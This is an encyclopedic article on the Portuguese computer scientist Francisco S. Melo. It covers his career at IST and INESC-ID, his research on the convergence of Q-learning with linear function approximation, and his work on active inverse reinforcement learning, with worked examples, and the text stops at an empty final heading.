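# Francisco S. Melo: career and research on learning agents

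## Who is Francisco S. Melo, and what path did his career take?

Francisco S. Melo is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. He is a Full Professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), the engineering school of the University of Lisbon, and a Senior Researcher at INESC-ID, a research institute that IST partly owns. In much of his early work, he studied when Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, reliably reaches a right answer. He has also studied how a machine can infer the goal of a task from a person's demonstrations, and how artificial agents can cooperate with people and with unfamiliar agents. Apart from a fellowship in the United States in 2008 and 2009, he has spent his career in Lisbon.

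### Rescue robots and a doctorate

Melo was born in Guarda in 1977. He received his degree in electrical and computer engineering from Instituto Superior Técnico (IST) in 2001 and his doctorate in the same field there in 2007. These dates come from his official IST biography, *Vice-President for Academic Affairs*. M. Isabel Ribeiro supervised his doctoral research at IST's Institute for Systems and Robotics (ISR). In his thesis acknowledgements, he says her classes on system theory made him want to do a PhD. IST later honoured Ribeiro for pioneering contributions to mobile robotics (Instituto Superior Técnico, 2018).

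From 2000 to 2004, ISR ran the RESCUE project, funded by FCT, the Portuguese science foundation. Lima, Custódio and colleagues (2003) describe it in *The RESCUE Project* as joint work by three research groups on teams of cooperating outdoor robots. The long-term aim, according to ISR's *The Rescue Project*, was search and rescue after a large catastrophe such as an earthquake. ISR's *Cooperative Navigation for Rescue Robots* describes one group of nearer-term tasks, which was to get a single wheeled robot to build a map from its camera and laser scanner, find its place on the map and pick a route.

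Melo's part, with Ribeiro and the ISR roboticist Pedro Lima, was a mathematical model of a population of identical robots moving between a fixed set of sites. They used automata, which are diagrams of states joined by labelled events. Such a model quickly becomes large, since even three robots and nine sites give 729 arrangements if each robot is tracked separately. The team therefore related properties of the large automaton to the same properties of the small automata for single robots. These properties include blocking, which means that the system can get stuck where it can no longer finish the task, and controllability, which means that a supervisor can keep the system to the desired behaviour by forbidding certain moves.

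In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Navigation Tasks*, Melo (2007) starts from the same kind of automaton. He then adds probabilities, to account for slipping wheels and sloping floors, and finally rewards, to define the robot's goal. The result is a Markov decision process, the model that nearly all his later work uses.

### Nine rooms and a robot

The thesis has a running example small enough to compute by hand. Nine rooms form a three-by-three grid, with Room 1 in the south-west corner, Room 3 in the north-west and Room 9 in the north-east. A robot must get from Room 1 to Room 9, where a disaster victim needs medical care until human help arrives.

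A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this task with five ingredients:

- The **states** are the nine rooms.
- The **actions** are north, south, east and west.
- The **transition probabilities** give the effect of each action. An action moves the robot one room in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, two rooms with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1. Where there is space for only one step, the robot takes that step with probability 0.9. Where there is a wall, it stays put.
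- The **reward function** gives 10 for every step that ends in Room 9, including steps that start there, and 0 for everything else.
- The **discount factor**, written γ, is 0.9. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its value, two steps later for 0.81, and so on.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the robot's next room depends only on its current room and action, not on how it got there. The discount factor makes a reward worth less the later the robot collects it. If actions always worked, a robot in Room 8, just south of the goal, could go north and collect 10 at once, but the 10 would be worth only 9 if the robot bumped into the east wall first.

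A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always go north, and go east once there is no more north" is a policy, and so is choosing directions at random. To compare actions one needs the Q-function: the expected discounted reward of taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*$, is the one for a robot that acts as well as possible after the first action. It satisfies

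$$Q^*(x,a) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x,a)\,\bigl[\,r(x,a,y) + \gamma \max_{b} Q^*(y,b)\,\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the present room, $a$ the action, $y$ the next room and $b$ the best action there. In words, an action is worth the reward it brings now plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads, averaged over the places it might lead.

Room 9 is the easy case. A robot that stays there receives 10 at every step, and 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … adds up to 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. In Room 8, going north succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was, so

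$$Q^*(8,\text{north}) = 0.9\,(10 + 0.9 \times 100) + 0.1\,(0 + 0.9\,Q^*(8,\text{north})),$$

which gives 98.9. Melo computed the whole table; these are the values for two of the rooms.

| Action | Room 1 (start) | Room 8 (just south of the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| North | 71.7 | 98.9 |
| East | 71.7 | 89.0 |
| South | 64.5 | 81.2 |
| West | 64.5 | 79.4 |

An optimal policy takes an action with the highest number in each room. North and east tie in Room 1, as expected from the grid's symmetry, so either action or any mixture of the two is optimal there.

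Melo used value iteration to fill in the table. This method starts with arbitrary numbers, puts them into the right-hand side of the equation, takes the result as the new numbers and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the numbers converge to $Q^*$. But value iteration requires knowing the transition probabilities and the reward function in advance, and a robot in an unfamiliar building knows neither. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, observes where it ends up and what reward it gets, and works towards a good policy from those observations alone. Q-learning does this by correcting an estimate of $Q^*$ after every step, without first modelling the building.

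### What the thesis added

Existing methods were enough for a single robot with perfect sensors in nine rooms. Melo's thesis covers the cases where the sensors are poor and where there is more than one robot.

A robot with poor sensors may be unable to tell for certain which room it is in, so it has to act on probabilities, say 70% for Room 5 and 30% for Room 6. Those probabilities become the state on which its decisions depend, and they have infinitely many possible combinations, too many to list in a table. The Q-function therefore has to be approximated with a limited number of adjustable parameters, and convergence is no longer guaranteed automatically, as it was for value iteration. Melo proposed approximate versions of Q-learning and of a related method, SARSA, and worked out conditions under which they converge. The convergence of such methods became the first main line of his research.

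In the second half of the thesis, Melo puts several robots in the same building. They share one reward, lose some of it if they crash, and do not talk to each other to coordinate, although each can see afterwards what the others did. Even a perfect Q-function does not guarantee that they will coordinate. When two robots meet at a doorway, it may be equally good for either to go first, but if they follow different plans, they collide or both stand waiting. Melo therefore combined Q-learning with biased adaptive play, in which each robot bases its choices on a record of recent joint actions until the team settles on one plan. He extended this procedure to problems with infinitely many states and proved that the robots end up coordinated.

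The guarantees require that the robots be given the map and, in the version with poor sensors, that they all share the same observations, for example from a building's security cameras. The tests were simulations on standard navigation maps. Melo and Ribeiro (2008) presented the multi-robot work at a robotics conference in *Reinforcement learning with function approximation for cooperative navigation tasks*, and a longer journal article followed in 2010.

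### Carnegie Mellon and the return to Lisbon

During his doctorate, Melo spent three months at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh with the research group of Manuela Veloso, a specialist in multi-robot systems who also sat on his thesis committee. After his thesis, he worked briefly in ISR's Computer Vision Lab, according to a short biography from LUMLIS, the Lisbon unit of a European network for machine learning research. He then returned to Carnegie Mellon as a postdoctoral fellow in the computer science department in 2008 and 2009.

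Around the end of his doctorate, Melo also began working with Manuel Lopes and Luis Montesano from ISR. He thanks both in his thesis for discussions. ISR's publication record for him, *Francisco Melo*, lists papers the three wrote together from 2007 to 2010, mostly on robots that learn by imitation. Their 2009 paper on choosing which demonstrations to ask for started his second line of research. Lopes later held posts in Finland, Britain and France before returning to IST, where he is now an Associate Professor and supervises students with Melo.

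Melo joined INESC-ID in 2009. In a short interview with the institute, *Francisco S. Melo* (INESC-ID, 2021), he said he began as an Associated Laboratory Researcher and became a senior researcher in 2010, when he also joined the IST faculty. INESC-ID is a private non-profit institute for computer science and electrical engineering that dates from 1999. IST owns 51% of it and its parent organisation, INESC, owns the rest (INESC-ID, 2026). The two appointments fit together because of these ties, and many IST professors do their research at the institute.

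The change of employer took Melo from ISR, a robotics institute, to GAIPS, a group at INESC-ID whose subjects include social robots, games and affective computing (software that detects or expresses emotion). Ana Paiva, a professor at Instituto Superior Técnico (IST), founded GAIPS and led it for years, according to IST's *Ana Paiva*. The initials once stood for the Portuguese for "Intelligent Agents and Synthetic Characters Group", the name in an older profile of Melo on NAU, a Portuguese platform for online courses. They now stand for "Group on Artificial Intelligence for People and Society".

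### Present posts

Melo describes himself as a Full Professor on his website but doesn't say when he was promoted. His staff profile at Instituto Superior Técnico, *Francisco António Chaves Saraiva de Melo*, lists him as an Associate Professor, but university web pages are often out of date. He passed the *agregação*, the Portuguese habilitation, while he was an Associate Professor, according to INESC-ID's *Francisco Melo completes his “Agregação” in Computer Science and Engineering*.

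IST's biography of him also lists him as head of GAIPS, as does GAIPS's *Francisco S. Melo*. INESC-ID's *Artificial Intelligence for People and Society* lists Rui Prada as the 2026 scientific coordinator of an INESC-ID research area with nearly the same name as the group. The two roles appear to be separate.

He sat on the executive committee of IST's computer science department in 2021 and 2022, where he was responsible for its finances, and took over coordinating the department's doctoral programme in 2023. He is IST's Vice-President for Academic Affairs for the 2024–2027 term, which began on 3 January 2024, when the re-elected president, Rogério Colaço, and his team took office, according to Instituto Superior Técnico's *governing board*. He still teaches, and his teaching list includes a doctoral course on reinforcement learning in autumn 2025 and a master's course on planning and learning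 in spring 2026.

### Students and co-supervisors

Melo's website lists twelve students who completed doctorates under his supervision between 2013 and 2025, five of them in 2023, and eight who are still working on theirs. He had a co-supervisor for all but one of the twelve, and the co-supervisors correspond quite closely to the stages of his career.

Paiva shared six of the twelve, beginning with Pedro Sequeira, who finished in 2013 and later returned to work with Melo as a postdoctoral researcher. Veloso shared two, Rui Silva and Kim Baraka, who both took dual doctorates from Carnegie Mellon and IST in 2020; the link with Pittsburgh outlasted the fellowship by more than a decade. Among the present students the most frequent co-supervisor is Alberto Sardinha, with four of the eight. He and Melo had supervised a master's thesis together as early as 2014, and he is a regular partner in the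 work on cooperation between agents. Pedro Santos, who has supervised mathematics students with Melo since the late 2010s, shares the supervision of Diogo Carvalho. (He is not the same person as Pedro Pinto Santos, one of Melo's current doctoral students.)

Melo also lists nearly sixty master's students who have completed their theses. Eight of them went on to do a doctorate with him, and three of his former doctoral students, Filipa Correia, Miguel Faria and Miguel Vasco, now appear on his website as co-supervisors.

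## When can Q-learning be trusted to converge?

Q-learning keeps an estimate of the optimal Q-function and corrects it after every step. Suppose a robot takes action $a$ in state $x$, receives reward $r$ and lands in state $y$. If it stores its estimate in a table, it changes one entry:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(y,b) - Q(x,a)\,\bigr].$$

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, form the target. The whole bracket is the gap between the target and the current entry, and the step size α sets how much of that gap to close. If every entry for the nine rooms starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first successful move north from Room 8 raises the entry for that move to 1, and many more visits bring it to 98.9. The table converges to $Q^*$ as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every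 state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite).

A table is no use when there are infinitely many states, as there were for the robots with poor sensors in Melo's thesis. Linear function approximation describes each state and action by a few numbers, called features and written $\phi_i(x,a)$, and learns one weight $\theta_i$ for each. The estimate is the weighted sum $Q_\theta(x,a) = \sum_i \phi_i(x,a)\,\theta_i$, and the update becomes

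$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\phi(x,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_\theta(y,b) - Q_\theta(x,a)\,\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the same as before. But each weight now affects the estimates for many states and actions, so correcting one estimate also changes others, including those used to compute the target.

### How a single weight can run away

Q-learning with function approximation can fail to converge even in a problem with one state. Suppose there are two actions, the reward is always zero, and the agent picks each action half the time. The only feature is 1 for the first action and 2 for the second, so the value estimates are θ and 2θ, where θ is the learned weight. The correct weight is θ = 0.

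Suppose the weight θ is positive and γ is 0.9. The second action always looks best, so the target is 0.9 × 2θ = 1.8θ. When the agent takes the first action, its estimate of θ is too low by 0.8θ, and the weight rises by 0.8αθ. When it takes the second action, its estimate of 2θ is too high by 0.2θ, and the weight falls by 2 × 0.2αθ = 0.4αθ because that action's feature is 2. On average the weight rises by 0.2αθ a step, so it grows faster as it gets larger.

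This could not happen with a table, because the second action would have its own entry, which would shrink towards zero and lower the target too. The problem arises only when three things are combined, which reinforcement learning researchers call the "deadly triad": function approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and experience from a different policy than the one being learned.

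### Two results from 2007

Melo published his first answers at the end of his doctorate. *Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Melo and Ribeiro, 2007) requires each feature to reach a peak size of 1 somewhere, and the absolute values of all the features to sum to at most 1 everywhere. All the other features are therefore zero at any one feature's peak. The paper also changes the update so that each weight is adjusted only from experience near its own feature's peak, in a neighbourhood that slowly narrows. In the one-state problem, with the features halved to 0.5 and 1, the second action would eventually be the only one changing the weight, and it always pulls the weight down.

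This version converges with probability 1, and its largest error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that of the approximation built from the values of $Q^*$ at the peaks. The same paper extends the guarantee to robots that cannot observe their state, if they know the map and can identify at least one state with certainty when they reach it. However, the restriction on features rules out most of the features people would like to use.

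Another 2007 paper, Melo and Ribeiro's *Convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation*, made the much bolder claim that the ordinary linear update converges whenever the features' absolute values sum to at most 1. Scaling the features down always meets this condition, so the theorem would have settled nearly every case.

The convergence result cannot be right as stated. The one-state problem with features 0.5 and 1 meets all its conditions, yet at γ = 0.9 a positive weight still grows by 0.05αθ a step on average. The proof fails at one inequality, where it needs a lower bound on the pull back towards the solution but has only an upper bound. The accompanying test did not reveal the problem. A simulated robot learned to reach one corner of a square room in 20,000 steps with three quite different sets of features, and its average discounted reward was between 8.2 and 8.6 with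 all of them. Linear Q-learning often works, which is one reason the conditions for its convergence are hard to identify.

### The 2008 condition

The result that later researchers cite most often came the following year, in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) kept the ordinary update and restricted the policy that gathers the experience. This learning policy, π, stays fixed, gives every action a nonzero probability, and leads to a steady pattern of visits to states. Sean Meyn was then at the University of Illinois, and Melo had just moved to Carnegie Mellon.

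The condition compares two matrices. The first, $\Sigma_\pi$, is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, the products of the features with each other, over the states and actions that π produces. The second, $\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)$, is the average over the same states, but with the greedy action in each state, meaning the one that looks best under the weights θ. Learning converges with probability 1 if

$$\Sigma_\pi > \gamma^2\,\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

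The matrix inequality means that, for every combination of the features with weights that are not all zero, the mean square over the actions taken must exceed γ² times the mean square over the greedy actions. With a single feature, each matrix is just the mean square of that feature.

The proof replaces the jerky path of the weights by a smooth one. When the steps are small, the randomness averages out and the weights follow a differential equation whose right-hand side is the expected update. Take two solutions of that equation from different starting points and let $\tilde\theta$ be the difference between them. Melo and his co-authors derive

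$$\frac{d}{dt}\|\tilde\theta\|^2 \le -2\,\tilde\theta^\top\Sigma_\pi\tilde\theta + 2\gamma\sqrt{\tilde\theta^\top\Sigma_\pi\tilde\theta \cdot \max_{i=1,2}\,\tilde\theta^\top\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta_i)\,\tilde\theta}\,.$$

The first term draws the two solutions together, while the second, which comes from the maximum in the target, can push them apart. When the condition holds, the first term outweighs the second, so all solutions converge to the same point, and so do the learning algorithm's weights. At that point, looking one step ahead and fitting the features to the result gives back the same weights.

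In the one-state problem, $\Sigma_\pi$ is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 when the agent chooses evenly. The greedy action for a positive weight is the second, so the right-hand side is 4γ². (For a negative weight it is only γ², and such weights always shrink.)

| Share of second action | γ | $\Sigma_\pi$ | 4γ² | Condition | Average change in a positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.96 | Holds | −0.4αθ |
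| 50% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.56 | Fails | −0.1αθ |
| 50% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.24 | Fails | +0.2αθ |
| 95% | 0.9 | 3.85 | 3.24 | Holds | −0.34αθ |

At γ = 0.8 the condition fails, but learning still converges. As the 2008 paper notes, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the actual threshold here is γ = 5/6. The condition concerns how closely the agent's experience matches the action that sets the target. In the last row, the agent chooses the second action 95% of the time, as it would if it acted greedily on a positive weight but picked at random one time in ten. That action also sets the target, so most of the agent's experience matches it and the weight shrinks again.

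The theorem's weakness is also this condition, which Melo and colleagues call "quite restrictive" and say "will seldom be met in practice". When γ is close to 1, it essentially requires the agent to already behave much like the policy it is trying to learn. To get around this, they suggest searching for the best policy only in the neighbourhood of the current one, adopting it, and repeating the process.

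Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, call a family of such assumptions "highly restrictive" and use the 2008 condition as their worked example. They show that the condition fails unless γ is small, even with a table, where Q-learning can converge without it. They also say that a factor of 2 is missing from its right-hand side. With four actions, no policy can meet the condition for a table once γ reaches 0.5, or about 0.35 if the missing factor is included. Melo's nine rooms use γ = 0.9, far above both limits.

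The missing factor matters less in the one-state problem, where the reward is zero. The proof then only has to compare a solution with the one that stays at zero, so the factor never arises. The objection that γ must be "extremely small" is therefore fair for the general theorem, but too strong when the condition is used as a guide to examples like this one.

The 2008 paper's second theorem covers SARSA, which builds its target from the next action the agent actually takes instead of the action with the highest estimated value. The theorem allows the policy to change as the weights change. SARSA converges if the policy responds smoothly enough, with no sudden switch from one action to another after a tiny change in the weights. But an agent that gradually stops exploring becomes greedy, and a greedy policy does switch suddenly, so the guarantee is lost as the agent approaches the behaviour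 one wants from it. Gordon had earlier proved that a basic form of SARSA at worst oscillates within a bounded region.

### Two sets of weights

Melo returned to the problem twelve years later with Diogo Carvalho, his doctoral student, and Pedro Santos. By then, DQN, which combined Q-learning with neural networks and learned to play Atari games, had made the question more pressing. DQN worked well in practice despite having all three parts of the deadly triad. One of its techniques was a target network, a second copy of the weights that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally.

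Carvalho, Melo and Santos, in *A new convergent variant of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2020), turned this trick into an algorithm they could analyse, coupled Q-learning. It has main weights $v$ and target weights $u$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \beta\,\phi(x,a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_u(y,b) - Q_v(x,a)\,\bigr],$$
$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\bigl[\,\phi(x,a)\,Q_v(x,a) - u\,\bigr].$$

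The step size α for the slow weights $u$ is much smaller than the step size β for the fast weights $v$. The target therefore hardly moves while $v$ is being updated, so fitting $v$ is an ordinary regression problem and $v$ settles down. The slow updates can then treat $v$ as already settled. They move $u$ towards the average of $\phi\, Q_v$, which is smaller than $v$, instead of copying $v$ as DQN does.

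The method converges because it moves the target weight u toward the average of $\phi\, Q_v$ instead of copying the fast weight. In the one-state problem with features 0.5 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the fast weight settles at 1.08u, so copying it would make the target weight grow by 8% each round indefinitely. The average of $\phi\, Q_v$ is only 0.625 × 1.08u = 0.675u, so the target weight shrinks to zero.

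The theorem requires linearly independent features, scaled if necessary to have length at most 1. It also requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, which can be drawn from a stored collection of past experience. It does not require the learning policy to be close to the optimal one.

#### Tests and reviews

Two of the three test domains were classic cases in which linear Q-learning diverges. One, known as θ → 2θ, has two states with features 1 and 2 and a single action that always leads to the second state. The other, computer scientist Leemon Baird's "star", has seven states and two actions. All rewards are zero in both. Ordinary Q-learning diverged on both, while coupled Q-learning converged to the correct values. Greedy-GQ, a competing method from *Toward Off-Policy Learning Control with Function Approximation* (2010) by Hamid Maei and colleagues, reduces a different measure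 of error and may stop at a local optimum. It also converged, but to a poorer solution on the star.

The third domain was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Over twelve choices of features, coupled Q-learning had the best average score in five, Greedy-GQ in five and ordinary Q-learning in two, though ordinary Q-learning had the best score overall. The differences were often smaller than the spread between runs. Coupled Q-learning also worked best most often with equal step sizes, which the theorem does not cover.

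NeurIPS published the reviews of *A new convergent variant of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2020). One reviewer admired how simple the stability analysis had become but warned that the bias in the solution "could be huge". The same reviewer wanted an example that meets the new assumptions but not those of 2008. The one-state problem at γ = 0.9, with the features halved and an even choice of actions, is such an example. Other reviewers doubted the error bound's assumption that the features are uncorrelated and all have the same mean square, σ. According to the paper, scaling can always achieve this, but one cannot scale the features freely and also keep their length below 1. The meta-review recommended acceptance, though not unanimously, and noted that the authors' response had not removed the concern about the quality of the solution.

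The concern was justified. If rewards are at most ρ in size, the error bound has an extra term,

$$\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{\gamma\rho}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which remains even when the features can represent $Q^*$ perfectly. With ten features, σ can be at most 0.1. For γ = 0.9 and ρ = 1, the extra term is then at least 810, although no value of $Q^*$ can exceed 10.

Chen and colleagues traced this to the discount factor, which coupled Q-learning in effect divides by the number of state–action pairs when it uses a table and uniform sampling. The algorithm therefore converges to the solution of a different problem, in which future rewards count for much less. The nine rooms have 36 state–action pairs, so a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.025. A robot that learned this way would choose a reward of 1 now over a reward of 39 one step later.

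They also showed that a target network alone does not guarantee convergence. In their counterexample, which has two states, two actions and one feature, Q-learning diverges when γ is above 5/6, with or without a target network. Their remedy is to add truncation, which caps target values at the largest value the rewards could produce. This keeps the estimates bounded, but they can still be wrong. In the one-state problem with features 1 and 2 and γ = 0.9, truncation at 10 would leave an initially positive weight stuck at 5.4 instead of 0.

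### Looking several steps ahead

In their next attempt, a 2023 preprint, Carvalho, Santos and Melo acknowledge that the 2020 method and similar ones converge to biased solutions, and propose a different method that leaves the discount factor unchanged. The journal version is *Multi-Bellman Operator for Convergence of q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025).

The Bellman operator performs one pass of value iteration, a one-step lookahead that shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Linear Q-learning then fits the result with its features, which can magnify errors by more than the lookahead shrinks them. The multi-Bellman operator applies the lookahead $n$ times before fitting, shrinking errors by a factor of $\gamma^n$. The magnification from fitting doesn't depend on $n$, so when $n$ is large enough, the lookahead and fitting together shrink errors.

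In the one-state problem at γ = 0.9, one lookahead followed by fitting multiplies a positive weight by 1.08. Two lookaheads multiply it by 1.2 × 0.81 = 0.972, so the weight shrinks. The general formula in the preprint is more conservative and gives $n$ = 12 for this problem. The preprint does not claim that the formula gives the smallest possible $n$.

For a large enough $n$, multi Q-learning converges with probability 1 to a unique solution. As $n$ grows, that solution approaches the best approximation of $Q^*$ that the features allow. This guarantee is much better than the one from 2020, but it still requires independent samples from a fixed distribution that covers every state and action.

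To build one target, the algorithm looks ahead through every sequence of $n$ actions, so the computation grows exponentially with $n$. With four actions, looking four steps ahead means trying 256 sequences, and looking twelve steps ahead means trying almost 17 million. The algorithm also needs a simulator or a learned model to try them in, whereas ordinary Q-learning needs only experience. Carvalho and colleagues, who used a simulator in their experiments, list both the computation and the need for a simulator or model as limitations. They expect that, in some cases, trying only some of the actions would save enough computation to outweigh the loss of the convergence guarantee.

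On θ → 2θ and a version of the star, they report that $n$ = 4 was both necessary and sufficient for convergence to the correct values. For θ → 2θ the arithmetic is the same as in the one-state problem, so two steps should be enough eventually, but a reduction of under 3% a round may be too slow to show in a limited run. They also tried three standard control tasks, with five runs of each:

- In cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, ordinary Q-learning failed with 16 features, and multi Q-learning succeeded from $n$ = 2.
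- In mountain car, every value of $n$ solved the task, including $n$ = 1, which is ordinary Q-learning.
- In acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its free end up to a given height, larger values of $n$ gave better and steadier results.

Other researchers have gone back to the unmodified algorithm. *Convergence Rates of Linear Q-Learning* (2025) cites the 2008 theorem as one of the results it builds on, and lets the learning policy change as fast as the weights do. The agent mostly takes the actions that currently look best, with some random exploration, much like the 95% agent in the one-state problem. With this policy, the weights of ordinary linear Q-learning approach a bounded region at a known rate, but they need not settle at a single point.

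## How can a learner choose which demonstrations to ask for?

Every version of Q-learning needs a reward function. Writing one was easy for the nine rooms, but many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner sees examples of what an expert does in various states, infers a reward function that explains them, and then computes its own policy for that reward.

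Melo came to IRL through robots that learn by imitation. He proposed a unified framework for imitation-like behaviour with Lopes, Ribeiro and José Santos-Victor in 2007, and published an overview of robot imitation with Lopes, Montesano and Santos-Victor in 2010. Copying an expert's movements can fail when the robot's body differs from the expert's, so it helps if the robot can infer the goal and find its own way of reaching it.

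### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Behaviour alone never determines the reward function. Suppose an expert always takes a shortest route to Room 9. This fits a reward of 10 in Room 9 and 0 elsewhere, but it also fits 20 and 0, or 15 and 5. It even fits a reward of 0 everywhere, because every policy is then equally good.

In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) distinguish this ambiguity, which remains even when the learner knows the expert's whole policy, from uncertainty about the policy itself. The learner has usually seen the expert act in only a few states, and the expert may have made mistakes there. More demonstrations help only with the second problem, and they take up the expert's time. The paper introduced active learning to IRL by having the learner pick a state and ask the expert what to do there,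 instead of taking whatever examples come.

### Asking where the policy is least certain

The algorithm starts from a model of a fallible expert. If the true reward function is $r$, the expert in state $x$ chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a \mid x, r) = \frac{e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta Q^*_r(x,b)}},$$

where $Q^*_r$ is the optimal Q-function for $r$, and η says how far the learner trusts the expert. At η = 0 the expert acts at random, and as η grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. With η = 0.1, an expert in Room 8 who is heading for Room 9 goes north 59% of the time, east 22%, south 10% and west 8%.

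The learner begins with a prior probability for each reward function and multiplies it by the likelihood of every observed action:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_i P(a_i \mid x_i, r),$$

where $D$ is the list of states and actions seen so far. Suppose the learner considers only two reward functions, equally likely at first, one with the goal in Room 9 and the other with the goal in Room 7, the south-east corner. By symmetry, an expert heading for Room 7 would go north from Room 8 only 10% of the time. A single observed move north therefore raises the probability of Room 9 from 50% to 85%, and a second raises it to 97%.

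Most problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. The algorithm therefore draws a sample of them from the posterior distribution $P(r \mid D)$ and computes the policy that each one implies. For every state $x$ and action $a$, it divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and finds $\mu_{xa}(k)$, the share of sampled policies whose probability for $a$ falls in bin $k$. The mean entropy of the state is

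$$\bar H(x) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a,k} \mu_{xa}(k)\,\ln \mu_{xa}(k),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The learner asks about the state with the highest mean entropy, adds the answer to $D$ and repeats the process.

Take four sampled reward functions and two actions, left and right.

| State | What the four policies do | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Left, left, left, left | 0 |
| B | Left, left, right, right | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

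In state B, half the policies give left a probability of 1 and half give it 0, so the entropy for left is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The entropy for right is the same, so their mean is also ln 2. The learner asks about B. It would ignore A even if the four reward functions differed greatly there, because the same action is best under all of them.

### When asking pays off

The first test in the 2009 paper used a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1, with a reward that peaked at 0.15. The learner was given the general shape of the reward but not the location of the peak. A starting demonstration covered three positions at each end, which showed only that the peak lay between them. In the run that Lopes and colleagues describe, the learner then asked for demonstrations at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which it had the right policy. This is close to bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval,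 although nobody had programmed the learner to bisect.

They then compared active queries with randomly chosen ones on two grids, with 50 trials on each. On a 15×15 grid, where the only unknown was which cell was the goal, active queries reached the same error as random ones with about a third of the samples. On a 10×10 grid, where every cell had its own unrelated reward, active queries gave no apparent advantage.

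The difference is how much one answer reveals about other states. When there is a single goal, a move north in one cell makes goals to the south less likely, which changes the predicted action in many other cells. Melo, Lopes and a colleague proved in 2010 that when the rewards are unrelated, some choice of rewards will produce any given policy. An answer about one cell then gives the learner almost no information about the rest, so it has to ask about all of them and the order hardly matters. Active learning therefore depends on a prior assumption that relates states to each other, such as a single goal or a few types of terrain, and how much it helps depends on how good that assumption is.

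The method also takes a lot of computation, because the learner has to solve an MDP for each sampled reward function. On a grid with 100 states, full sampling meant solving about 12,000 MDPs. In both grid comparisons, the learner instead searched for a highly probable reward function and then sampled only around it. This cut the number to about 70, but the learner can miss other reward functions that explain the demonstrations well.

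### A guarantee from binary search

The entropy rule came with no bound on the number of questions. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtained one by building on the resemblance to bisection. Their algorithm, GBS-IRL, begins with a finite list of candidate reward functions. It turns each into a hypothesis $h$, with $h(x,a) = 1$ if action $a$ is optimal in state $x$ and −1 if it is not. If $p(h)$ is the current probability of a hypothesis, the learner computes

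$$W(x) = \max_a \sum_h p(h)\,h(x,a)$$

and normally asks about the state where $W$ is lowest. A value of 1 means that all the candidates agree on an action. With two actions, an even split gives 0. After each answer, the candidates that agree with it gain probability and the others lose some, but none drops to zero, since the expert may have been wrong.

The rule has one exception, which applies when only one candidate changes its recommendation between two states but the overall prediction changes anyway. That candidate must carry a lot of weight, so the learner checks it by asking about one of the two states, chosen at random.

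After $t$ questions, the probability that the leading hypothesis is wrong is at most

$$|H|\,(1-\lambda)^t, \qquad \lambda = \varepsilon\,\min\left\{\frac{1-c^*}{2},\,\frac14\right\},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of candidates and $c^*$ measures how poorly the available questions divide them. With two actions and the same error rate in every state,

$$\varepsilon = (1-2\hat\nu)\left[\frac{1-\nu}{1-\hat\nu} - \frac{\nu}{\hat\nu}\right],$$

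where ν is the expert's true error rate and $\hat\nu$ is the rate that the learner assumes.

The theorem has four main conditions. The true hypothesis must be on the list, every candidate must recommend exactly one action in each state, and the learner must overestimate the error rate. A chain of states must also connect any two states, with only one candidate changing its recommendation at each link.

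A longer version of the line search meets these conditions. It has 501 positions, and the peak is in one of the 500 gaps between them. Under each candidate, the correct move is right at positions before its gap and left at positions after it. Here $c^*$ can be taken as 0. If the expert errs 10% of the time and the learner assumes 20%, ε is 0.375 and λ is about 0.094. According to the bound, about 99 questions are enough to be 95% sure of the right hypothesis. Plain bisection would need nine if the expert never erred. Doubling the number of candidates would add only about seven questions to the bound.

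Few practical problems meet these conditions. If the list contains every possible policy, the chain condition fails. When several actions are equally good, as in the paper's test problems, $c^*$ can easily reach 1, which makes λ 0. Melo and Lopes offer modified versions of the algorithm for such cases, with weaker guarantees.

#### Experiments and rivals

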